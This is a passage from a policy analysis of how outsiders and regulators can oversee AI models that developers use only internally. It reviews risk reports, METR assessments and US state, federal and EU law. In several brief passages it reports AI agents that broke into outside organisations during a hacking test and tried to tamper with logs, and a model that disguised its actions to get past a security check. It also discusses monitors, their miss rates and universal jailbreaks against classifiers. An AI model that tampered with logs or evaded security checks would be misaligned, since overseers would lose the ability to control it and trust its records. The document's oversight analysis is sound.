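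They also describe limits that could weaken the loop. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If experiments are the constraint, agents that produce ten times as many ideas will mostly lengthen the queue for chips. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress might therefore surge while AI improves the parts of training it is good at, then slow when the other parts hold it back.

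The finding is consistent with METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic. An acceleration that is not self-sustaining would fade if the company stopped adding people and chips, but companies keep adding both. How much progress a delay hides depends only on the current pace. A legislator can therefore take the table above seriously while doubting that the acceleration will ever become self-sustaining.

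### What could hold a single company back

A company that pulls ahead still has competitors. OpenAI once told American officials that it was four to six months ahead, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up five months later. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI was close in the American race and that developers in China and Japan were catching up faster than intelligence agencies had expected. This evidence that competitors catch up is stronger than any yet offered for a permanent lead.

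It may not hold if the loop gets much stronger, because a five-month lead at three times the normal pace equals fifteen months of normal progress. Modelling by RAND, a research organisation, finds that rivals converge under some conditions and that the gap becomes permanent under others. Secrecy also weakens competition. The Japanese company Sakana AI claims frontier performance for a system that switches between publicly available models, but the system cannot use a model that another company keeps in-house.

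Employees are probably the best protection against a plot by their own leaders, at least while the company needs them, because they can refuse to take part, resign or warn the authorities. Stix and colleagues worry that this leverage will shrink as AI does more of the work. Investors also have some power, since outside money funds most of these companies' spending, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A company that stopped releasing models would have to persuade investors to keep paying. But investors mainly want a return, and they might accept secrecy if they thought the hidden model was valuable enough.

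The most serious objection to the idea of a secret surge is that limited computing power could prevent it. Stix and colleagues assume that a company could achieve one almost entirely through better software, without the new data centres that would alert outsiders. Historically, algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and some of the best methods bring large gains only at large scale. If that remains true, a company can't get far ahead without using chips and electricity that outsiders can measure. But these checks do little against theft or a single malicious employee.

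Faster research also has benefits, including for safety. According to Stix and colleagues, Google DeepMind expects AI to eventually do most of the intellectual work of safety research, because people alone could not keep up with more capable models. A rule that kept models out of internal research would slow this work too. Temporary restrictions seem bearable, however. When OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model for further testing, an employee quoted by Transformer said this came "at expense to internal acceleration", and the company later returned the model to internal use with better safeguards.

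Safety research might not speed up as much as other research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. It is much harder to check results on whether a model hides its aims, so safety work could fall behind even if every team had the same agents. A company could compensate by giving its safety teams a larger share of the computing power, though this would slow the company down somewhat.

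## What outsiders can see before a model is released

Much of what the public knows about AI models comes from people who use them. Kwon and Casper write that a release brings reports from users, analysis by independent researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. None of this needs the developer's permission. A rival can run any benchmark on a model it can pay to use. Companies also often fix a problem once the public can see it.

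Before release, outsiders mostly learn what the developer chooses to disclose. They cannot reliably tell which models the staff use, what those models can do, what they are used for, whether the company follows its own safety rules, or what worrying behaviour it has seen. Even a release mainly helps outsiders learn what the model can do. Customers still don't see the version that staff use, which has extra permissions and weaker refusals.

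### Five sources of information

| Source | Who controls it | How late it comes | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card | The developer | Usually at release, so six weeks after staff got Mythos Preview | Anyone who can use the model |
| Risk report | The developer | Up to six months after the events, for Anthropic's August 2026 report | Reviewers whom the developer shows more than the public version |
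| Invited evaluator | The developer sets the access and can often redact | Weeks or months of work, then the developer's own review | Rarely anyone except the evaluator |
| Incident disclosure | The developer, or a victim that notices | From a few days to eight months in the 2026 cases | Victims, for the part that affected them |
| Whistleblower | The employee | Potentially at once | Journalists or officials, if there are documents |

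State and European laws also require companies to send some reports to the authorities, but the public mostly depends on these five sources. A company may never publish a system card for a model it never releases, which makes the periodic risk report more important.

Anthropic's 186-page second risk report came out on 14 August and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) that it had not noticed earlier, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Readers had apparently relied on an earlier rating that even Anthropic did not know was too favourable. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, but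 his favourable verdict assumes that it did not silently leave out the worst.

Invited evaluators see more, but the terms of their access vary widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators received far more data, but Anthropic then removed from the assessment most of the evidence they had found most informative. A review without redactions is not necessarily more open, because the company may have shown the evaluators little that it would want to remove.

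Even the deeper assessment had limits unrelated to redaction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore question how the company interpreted its benchmark scores but could not rerun the tests. Anthropic also gave METR substitute codenames for the models, according to The Indian Express. An outsider who later hears a model's real codename may be unable to match it to METR's account.

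Without the developer's help, an incident becomes public only if someone outside the company notices it. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered did not notice the intrusions. If an agent misbehaves entirely within the developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it.

Of the five sources, only whistleblowers are outside the company's control. In November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly warned that unreleased models were too dangerous. Such warnings can come before a model is released, but outsiders can do little with them unless the employees can show evidence. Employees can also be honestly mistaken. Anthropic's researchers gave METR different explanations of why the company was speeding up, and each probably saw only part of what was happening.

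### The circularity problem

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators. A regulator needs information about an internal model to establish that it has authority over the model, but may need that authority to get the information.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, data and model weights, but the officials would already have to know which companies to investigate. If a little-known company trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research, no customer would complain about it and no journalist would review it. Officials would then have no reason to make the demand that would show them how capable the model is.

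A law can break this circle by making the company act first, for example by requiring any firm above a spending threshold to register. New York's law requires registration, but Kwon and Casper note that this identifies the developers and not their internal systems. Officials already know about the largest developers, such as Anthropic, but they don't know when one of them has a new model unless someone tells them.

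Access reduces this problem but doesn't end it, because a regulator still has to know what to ask for. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, METR met often with the two people it believed knew most about measuring AI's effect on research at Anthropic, and it still had to revise its view of the possible bottlenecks as it received more detailed information. An agency that sent only one written request would probably have kept the first, mistaken view. Regular reports give a regulator a place to start, but it also needs the power and staff to ask follow-up questions.

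### Two checks on Anthropic's risk reports

METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic wrote about the danger of AI automating research. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

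METR doubted what the staff survey could show, and found that Anthropic had miscounted it by treating one missing answer as a negative one. METR's more basic objection was that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so contribute to the danger, well before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

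It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that the risk report lacked, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports was informative only because Opus 4.6 was on sale, so people would have noticed such automation and talked about it. For a model that only employees can use, a lack of public reports would be almost no evidence.

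The review led to corrections, and METR wrote a second version to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By then Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger Mythos Preview.

The August report raised a different issue. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. According to Brinsa, the public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two but included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor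 of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public wording was defensible because Anthropic's central estimate was below two and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But when a commitment takes effect at two, readers most need to know how close the estimate is, and "not yet" could describe 1.97 as easily as 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded, as KSL reported, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

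That review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed, so any early warning the threshold was meant to give reached the public late. During those weeks, Anthropic finished training at least two more models.

An expert could find the main faults in the February report by reading it closely, because they were faults of reasoning. Finding the problem with the August report required comparing it with the private version. A regulator that receives only public reports could therefore catch weak arguments but would miss selective wording. Two reports from one company are too few to show how common either fault is. Selective wording by other developers would be hard to find unless they also let an outsider read what they leave out.

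### What fuller reports would contain

Charnock and colleagues argue that existing laws don't specify what developers should disclose about internal models. They propose a list of questions in four categories:

| Category | What the developer would disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones, and where they are far ahead; scores on a few public benchmarks of programming and AI research; the share of internal computation that goes to them |
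| Usage | The kinds of task they do; whether they usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safeguards | The monitoring, logging and human approval in place; how the company has tried to defeat these; results of tests for misalignment and for how well humans can monitor the models |
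| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for employees; roughly how many people have access and how senior they are; which behaviour the company watches for and what it would do about it; how it reviews its practices |

Most of these questions have short answers, and some of the answers reveal a lot. A company that lets agents run for days and has experts review 20% of changes to its training process is in a very different position from one whose agents run for minutes and whose experts review every change. The benchmark scores are less useful because, as Charnock and colleagues concede, the strongest models may soon reach the ceiling of the suggested tests. ai.rud.is reports that this has already happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research.

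In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues ask for an argument that the model is safe, not just a set of answers. They want one format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. The guide's risk indicators combine two sources of threat, one of them insiders, with three risk factors. Harm requires all three factors and at least one threat, much as a crime requires means, motive and opportunity.

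Because of this structure, a developer can argue that a model is safe by showing that any one of the three factors is missing. Anthropic did something like this when it argued that Opus 4.6 was too unreliable to have undermined its own assessment. When a later model is reliable, the company has to argue that a different factor is missing, and a regulator who reads successive reports can see the change. Maheshwari and colleagues would send the indicators on insiders mainly to regulators, in confidence. That seems sensible, because a disloyal employee could also learn about weak controls from a public report.

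The two proposals differ on timing. Maheshwari and colleagues want a report whenever staff get a substantially more capable or riskier model. A report on Mythos Preview would then have come in late February instead of on 7 April. But the developer would still decide what counts as "substantially", and might never report a model that it retrains a little every week. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The 90-day limit covers gradual retraining, but it may be too long. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic's models gain about seven points on the company's capability index in 90 days, which is more than the five points by which its internal models lead its public ones on average.

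### One figure and its three readers

Anthropic has voluntarily published one figure of this kind, the share of its AI research that Claude leads. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale designed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

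The trend is probably more useful to the public than the level. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a large change even if the rating method is rough, provided that Anthropic used the same method throughout. But the figure does not show which research Claude leads. The same 26% could consist of data clean-up and internal dashboards at one company and include the tests that decide whether the next model is safe at another. The public also cannot check the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

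Companies' commercial interests are another reason to treat their figures with caution. When Anthropic published figures on AI-written code in June, Tom's Hardware noted that they were self-reported, unaudited and published days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

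A regulator could ask for the share broken down by task, the records behind a random sample of ratings, and the proportion of the work that people reviewed. It could also test the monitoring figures that Anthropic published alongside the share. In August about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 that month. A separate system, which checked transcripts afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

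Anthropic says the flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week. If each case is a single transcript, people look at about one in a million or fewer through this route. The published figures don't show whether that number is low because the agents behave well or because the monitors miss things. A regulator could find out by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, or by planting bad ones to see whether the system catches them.

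Competitors learn more from more detailed disclosures. From the 26% figure, a rival can learn that this much automation is possible and that Anthropic may be getting faster, which might push the rival to automate more of its own research. The figure does not show how to do so. Anthropic evidently considers the headline figure safe to share, since it has called on other developers to publish theirs. Regulators most need a breakdown by task, but competitors would also want that most, because it would show where in the training process agents save the most time.

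### The case for secrecy

Developers' strongest argument for redactions is about safety as well as money. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's acceleration assessment by saying that giving other companies a roadmap would also "make the risks METR is worried about worse", according to ETV Bharat.

Less dramatic disclosures carry similar risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of a model's family could reveal a new training run long before release. News that a company was shifting much of its computing power to internal use could lead rivals to do the same. A detailed account of the safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model avoid them.

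Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. Sensitive facts that lose their value quickly, such as which family a model belongs to, could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given the British and American government testing institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways to defeat them, including universal jailbreaks (methods of getting past the safeguards on almost any subject), and the companies used the results to strengthen the safeguards.

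Confidential reporting answers most of the argument about competitors, but not a company's worry about its reputation. Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator may still dislike what it reads, but argue that developers benefit from finding such problems early. That may be true over several years, but it is less persuasive to a company about to sell shares. Still, the report exists partly so that a regulator can object, so the risk of disapproval is a poor reason to withhold it.

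Confidential reports also have drawbacks. Readers would have to trust the regulator's judgement, much as they now have to trust METR's. An agency without technical staff might file a 186-page report without reading it. A leak could also give competitors the information the company had tried to protect, and the risk increases with the number of people who see the report. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* describes critics of the redactions who want Congress to see METR's full report, and thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A small agency with secure premises would probably leak less than a congressional committee, and it would be better placed to ask follow-up questions.

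The extra work would be modest, at least in this case. Anthropic has already written a private version of its August report, and METR has written its assessment of about 100 pages. An agency with the authority to request these documents could read them without anyone writing a new one.

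## Internal use under United States law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. The three laws share much of their wording. Each requires public reports only when a model is released, but also imposes separate duties on internal use, which give a state agency some information about models that nobody outside the company can use.

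### What counts as deployment in California

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. Employees are not third parties, so a company can use a model throughout its business without deploying it. Letting a partner firm use the model in its own work does count, even if the public doesn't have access yet. OpenAI therefore probably deployed GPT-5.6, as SB 53 defines the term, when it gave its first vetted partners access in June.

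A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. The report must give the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and some basic facts. A large frontier developer, meaning one above the revenue threshold, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as the report.

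A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition includes risks inside the company, because the danger can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it.

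### The duties on internal use

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Three of the ten topics it must cover concern models before release. The developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

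The statute does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how far they rely on its output. A company might decide that use is extensive once half of its technical staff have access. Ten researchers could then spend a year using a helpful-only model to write training code without the company having to conduct the review.

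Kwon and Casper treat the phrase as the threshold for duties on internal use in general. That seems too broad, because the phrase appears in only one of the ten topics. The duty to describe and follow a process for managing internal risk and the duty to report to the state do not depend on it. The missing definition mainly weakens the review before widespread staff use, though a review at that point could prevent the most harm.

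Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. The developer can set a different schedule if the schedule is reasonable and it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries.

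The regulator, like the public, gets only a summary, which makes confidentiality harder to defend than if the regulator saw the details. The word "any" is another weakness, since a company that has made no new assessment has nothing to summarise. If the company had promised an assessment in its own framework, it might be breaking that framework, but it decides what the framework promises.

The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that late amendments cut from $10 million. By comparison, one of OpenAI's heaviest internal users would consume nearly $1.9 million of computation a year at customer prices. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A developer below the revenue threshold does not have to send summaries to the state, however capable its in-house model is. It must report serious incidents, but the statute sets no penalty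 for failing to do so.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover wording like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

### Which incidents a company must report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and the reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These deadlines apply whether or not the developer has released the model.

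The definition covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

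Only the last kind of critical safety incident can give the state a warning before anyone is hurt. If a spy copied the weights of an unreleased model, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was injured. According to the Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

This also helps to explain why OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been injured, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. The agents did try to tamper with logs, but they were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, or that the behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's long-horizon model is perhaps a better fit for the fourth category, because it disguised its actions to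 get past a security check during ordinary internal use. But it also told its user what it was doing, which makes it harder to call this deception.

Employees can report dangers that fall short of this definition. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update whoever made a report monthly, and share the reports with officers and directors quarterly.

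A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably excludes an ordinary engineer who uses an in-house model every day and sees it misbehave. Late amendments removed protection for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaint that those changes narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, including for employees outside the covered category who report violations of the act. An engineer may therefore have some protection when reporting that the company has broken its own framework, but less when reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

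### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's wording, including the phrase "use it extensively internally". The Illinois entries below are based partly on the engrossed bill, a version printed before final passage.

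| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer must register | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2027 |
| Summary of internal risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
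| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but not its models, so registration solves only half of the circularity problem. Large developers must also pay the office's running costs, which could help it hire people who understand the reports.

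The 72 hours start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but New York uses the same four incident categories, which exclude a theft that injures nobody. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

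New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A public release would normally meet this condition, because people in New York would use the model. A company that trained an in-house model elsewhere and kept it off the computers in its New York office might avoid the law.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires a check by someone outside the company. From 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines both compliance with the act and the company's internal controls. Under the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly, the audit covers the whole section that contains the framework and the summaries of internal risk. The auditor can read unredacted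 versions of what the company publishes, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and without taking notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit could show, for example, that a company promised to assess each of its models before staff used them but did not assess two of them. It would not necessarily show that a model was dangerous. A company with a vague framework could comply fully and get a good report while giving its agents far too much freedom.

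Illinois requires an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, all of which California's SB 53 already requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) incorrectly describes these requirements as going beyond California's. Both states differ from New York, whose act has no whistleblower provisions.

### A model that is never released

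Suppose a company with well over $500 million in revenue, and offices in California and New York, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold in both states. Staff use the model for five months in 2027, and then the company retires it without releasing it. The company already has a published framework from earlier models, and it sends its summaries at the end of each quarter.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Legal duty |
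| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Training begins | A current disclosure statement must be on file in New York, and the published framework must cover the model |
| 12 April | Staff start to use the model | No notice to either state; a review within the company if it considers the planned use extensive |
| 30 June | First summary falls due | Summary of any internal risk assessment, in confidence, to the Office of Emergency Services and New York's office |
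| 12 September | The company retires the model | No notice |
| 30 September | Second summary falls due | The same as in June |

The company never has to publish a transparency report, because it never deploys the model. If a critical safety incident occurred on 1 June and the company recognised it at once, it would have to tell New York by 4 June and California by 16 June. Otherwise, officials would first receive information on 30 June, 79 days after staff started using the model, in a summary of the company's assessment. The company doesn't have to name the model in the summary or include the date staff got access. Officials would learn about this model only if the assessment discussed it and the company included that discussion in the summary.

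A shorter period of internal use can end before any report covers it. If staff instead got the model on 5 July and the company released it on 16 August, the six weeks of internal use would fall between the summaries of 30 June and 30 September. The state would learn of the model from the public transparency report, on the same day as everyone else. If the company retired the model on 16 August without releasing it, the state might hear nothing until 30 September, more than six weeks after the last employee used it.

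Six weeks of internal use would often fall entirely between two quarterly reports. The reports are about 91 days apart, so a 42-day period that starts on a random date has a (91 − 42) / 91, or 54%, chance of falling between them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, from 24 February to 7 April 2026. That period included the end of a quarter, but only because of when it began. Five months of use would always include at least one quarterly report. If reports were due every six months, which California might accept as reasonable, a five-month period would have about a 16% chance of falling between them.

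The quarterly summaries are still useful. A company that uses a series of models in-house has to keep describing the risks, and an agency that compares the summaries could notice changes in the company's safeguards or in how it uses the models. The summaries are much less useful for warning the state about a particular model before staff depend on it.

### How far California can verify what it receives

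In their November study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the law as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. They present this as a way to gather evidence for later rules, since acting too early could entrench bad policy and waiting could leave people exposed. They say much will depend on early choices, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports.

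For internal use, the law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking what they report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but does not expressly empower it to demand the assessment behind a summary, question the staff who wrote it or test the model. The attorney general could presumably get such material in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to bring one. Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in either the California or the New York law.

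The public will learn even less. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents. The report doesn't have to include anything from the summaries of internal risk, or even the number of summaries the office received.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues consider SB 53 insufficient. They call for stronger evaluation and assessment, enough information on serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates its own development. Some contributors now work for organisations the law directly concerns. One is at the Office of Emergency Services and another is at Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. They know the subject well but have an interest in how demanding the rules become.

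### Federal measures mostly concern release

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further than the state laws by letting the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper explain that the Act's evaluations would test for scheming and loss of control, which are as much a danger in internal use as after release. A company that used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model purely for its own research would arguably have to cooperate, if such research counts as use in interstate commerce.

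The bill's prohibition applies only to deployment, which it defines as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that refused to cooperate could not lawfully release its model, but the ban would not stop its staff from using it. The ban therefore gives a company that does not plan to release its model little reason to cooperate.

The measures the federal government has taken are voluntary. One is the examination of up to 30 days before release under the executive order of June 2026, which Tam describes as a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. The examination can overlap with internal use, so examiners might discover a dangerous ability while only staff have the model. But the arrangement as described is tied to a planned release, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that the company intends to use only internally. Testing a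 model's hacking ability also reveals little about the permissions it has inside the company or who reads its logs.

The limits on releasing particular models also fail to cover internal use. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as the government had asked, which reduced the number of outsiders who could misuse the model but placed no known limit on OpenAI's own staff or tests. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion during one of those tests. The safeguards that limit AI research with Fable 5 apply to customers, while Anthropic's researchers use the company's models for that work.

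In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures apply to the whole company, so they could cover internal use more naturally than a test before release. A board committee could ask who has access to an unreleased model, and an auditor could check the answer. But each company can decide how far to take these measures, and no court can enforce the agreement. The accord may still help a director or auditor who wants a reason to ask such questions.

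### Whether the state laws will last

The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws without new legislation. An executive order issued shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. Neither step repeals a state law, which stays in force unless a court blocks it or the state gives way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* confirms that the federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI, but finds that states are converging on published safety frameworks, with bills also in Michigan and Massachusetts. Tam, writing after the September accord, still tells companies to prepare for the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

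Congress could override state laws such as California's SB 53. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts (displaces) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The second exception could matter for a model that a company keeps from the public but uses in work for the government.

Tam reports that several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before deployment, but that none has become law. The November 2026 elections improved the bills' chances, but they are still not good. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident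 reports might attract that much support. Both would help regulate internal use if Congress defined incidents more broadly than the states have.

A federal law could also make matters worse by copying SB 53 and forbidding states to go further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough. The incidents of 2026 have since strengthened its argument. A federal law that used SB 53's definition of an incident would still not cover most of what went wrong that year.

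California may change its own law first. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for legislation to close what *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes as a gap in federal oversight. The recommendations include independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, Random Lengths News, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to build its own successors. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. These two laws could supply the inspectors, but the legislature would still have to require companies to give them access to models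 before release.

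## Internal use under the EU AI Act

Unlike California's SB 53, the EU AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use. The Act grew out of European product safety law, in which duties begin when a company places a product on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act applies to a model used only inside the company that built it.

### The system and the model inside it

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many products. A system is one or more models together with the software, tools and permissions that let them act.

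The rules for systems depend mostly on what people use them for. "High-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring carry heavy duties, which start in December 2027 at the earliest, but most AI falls into the minimal-risk category, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. An in-house agent that writes training code would probably be in that category. The duties that address catastrophic dangers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Even if the Act covers a company's in-house agent, the company could therefore have very little to do unless the Act also covers the model inside the agent.

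### Supplying a system for "own use"

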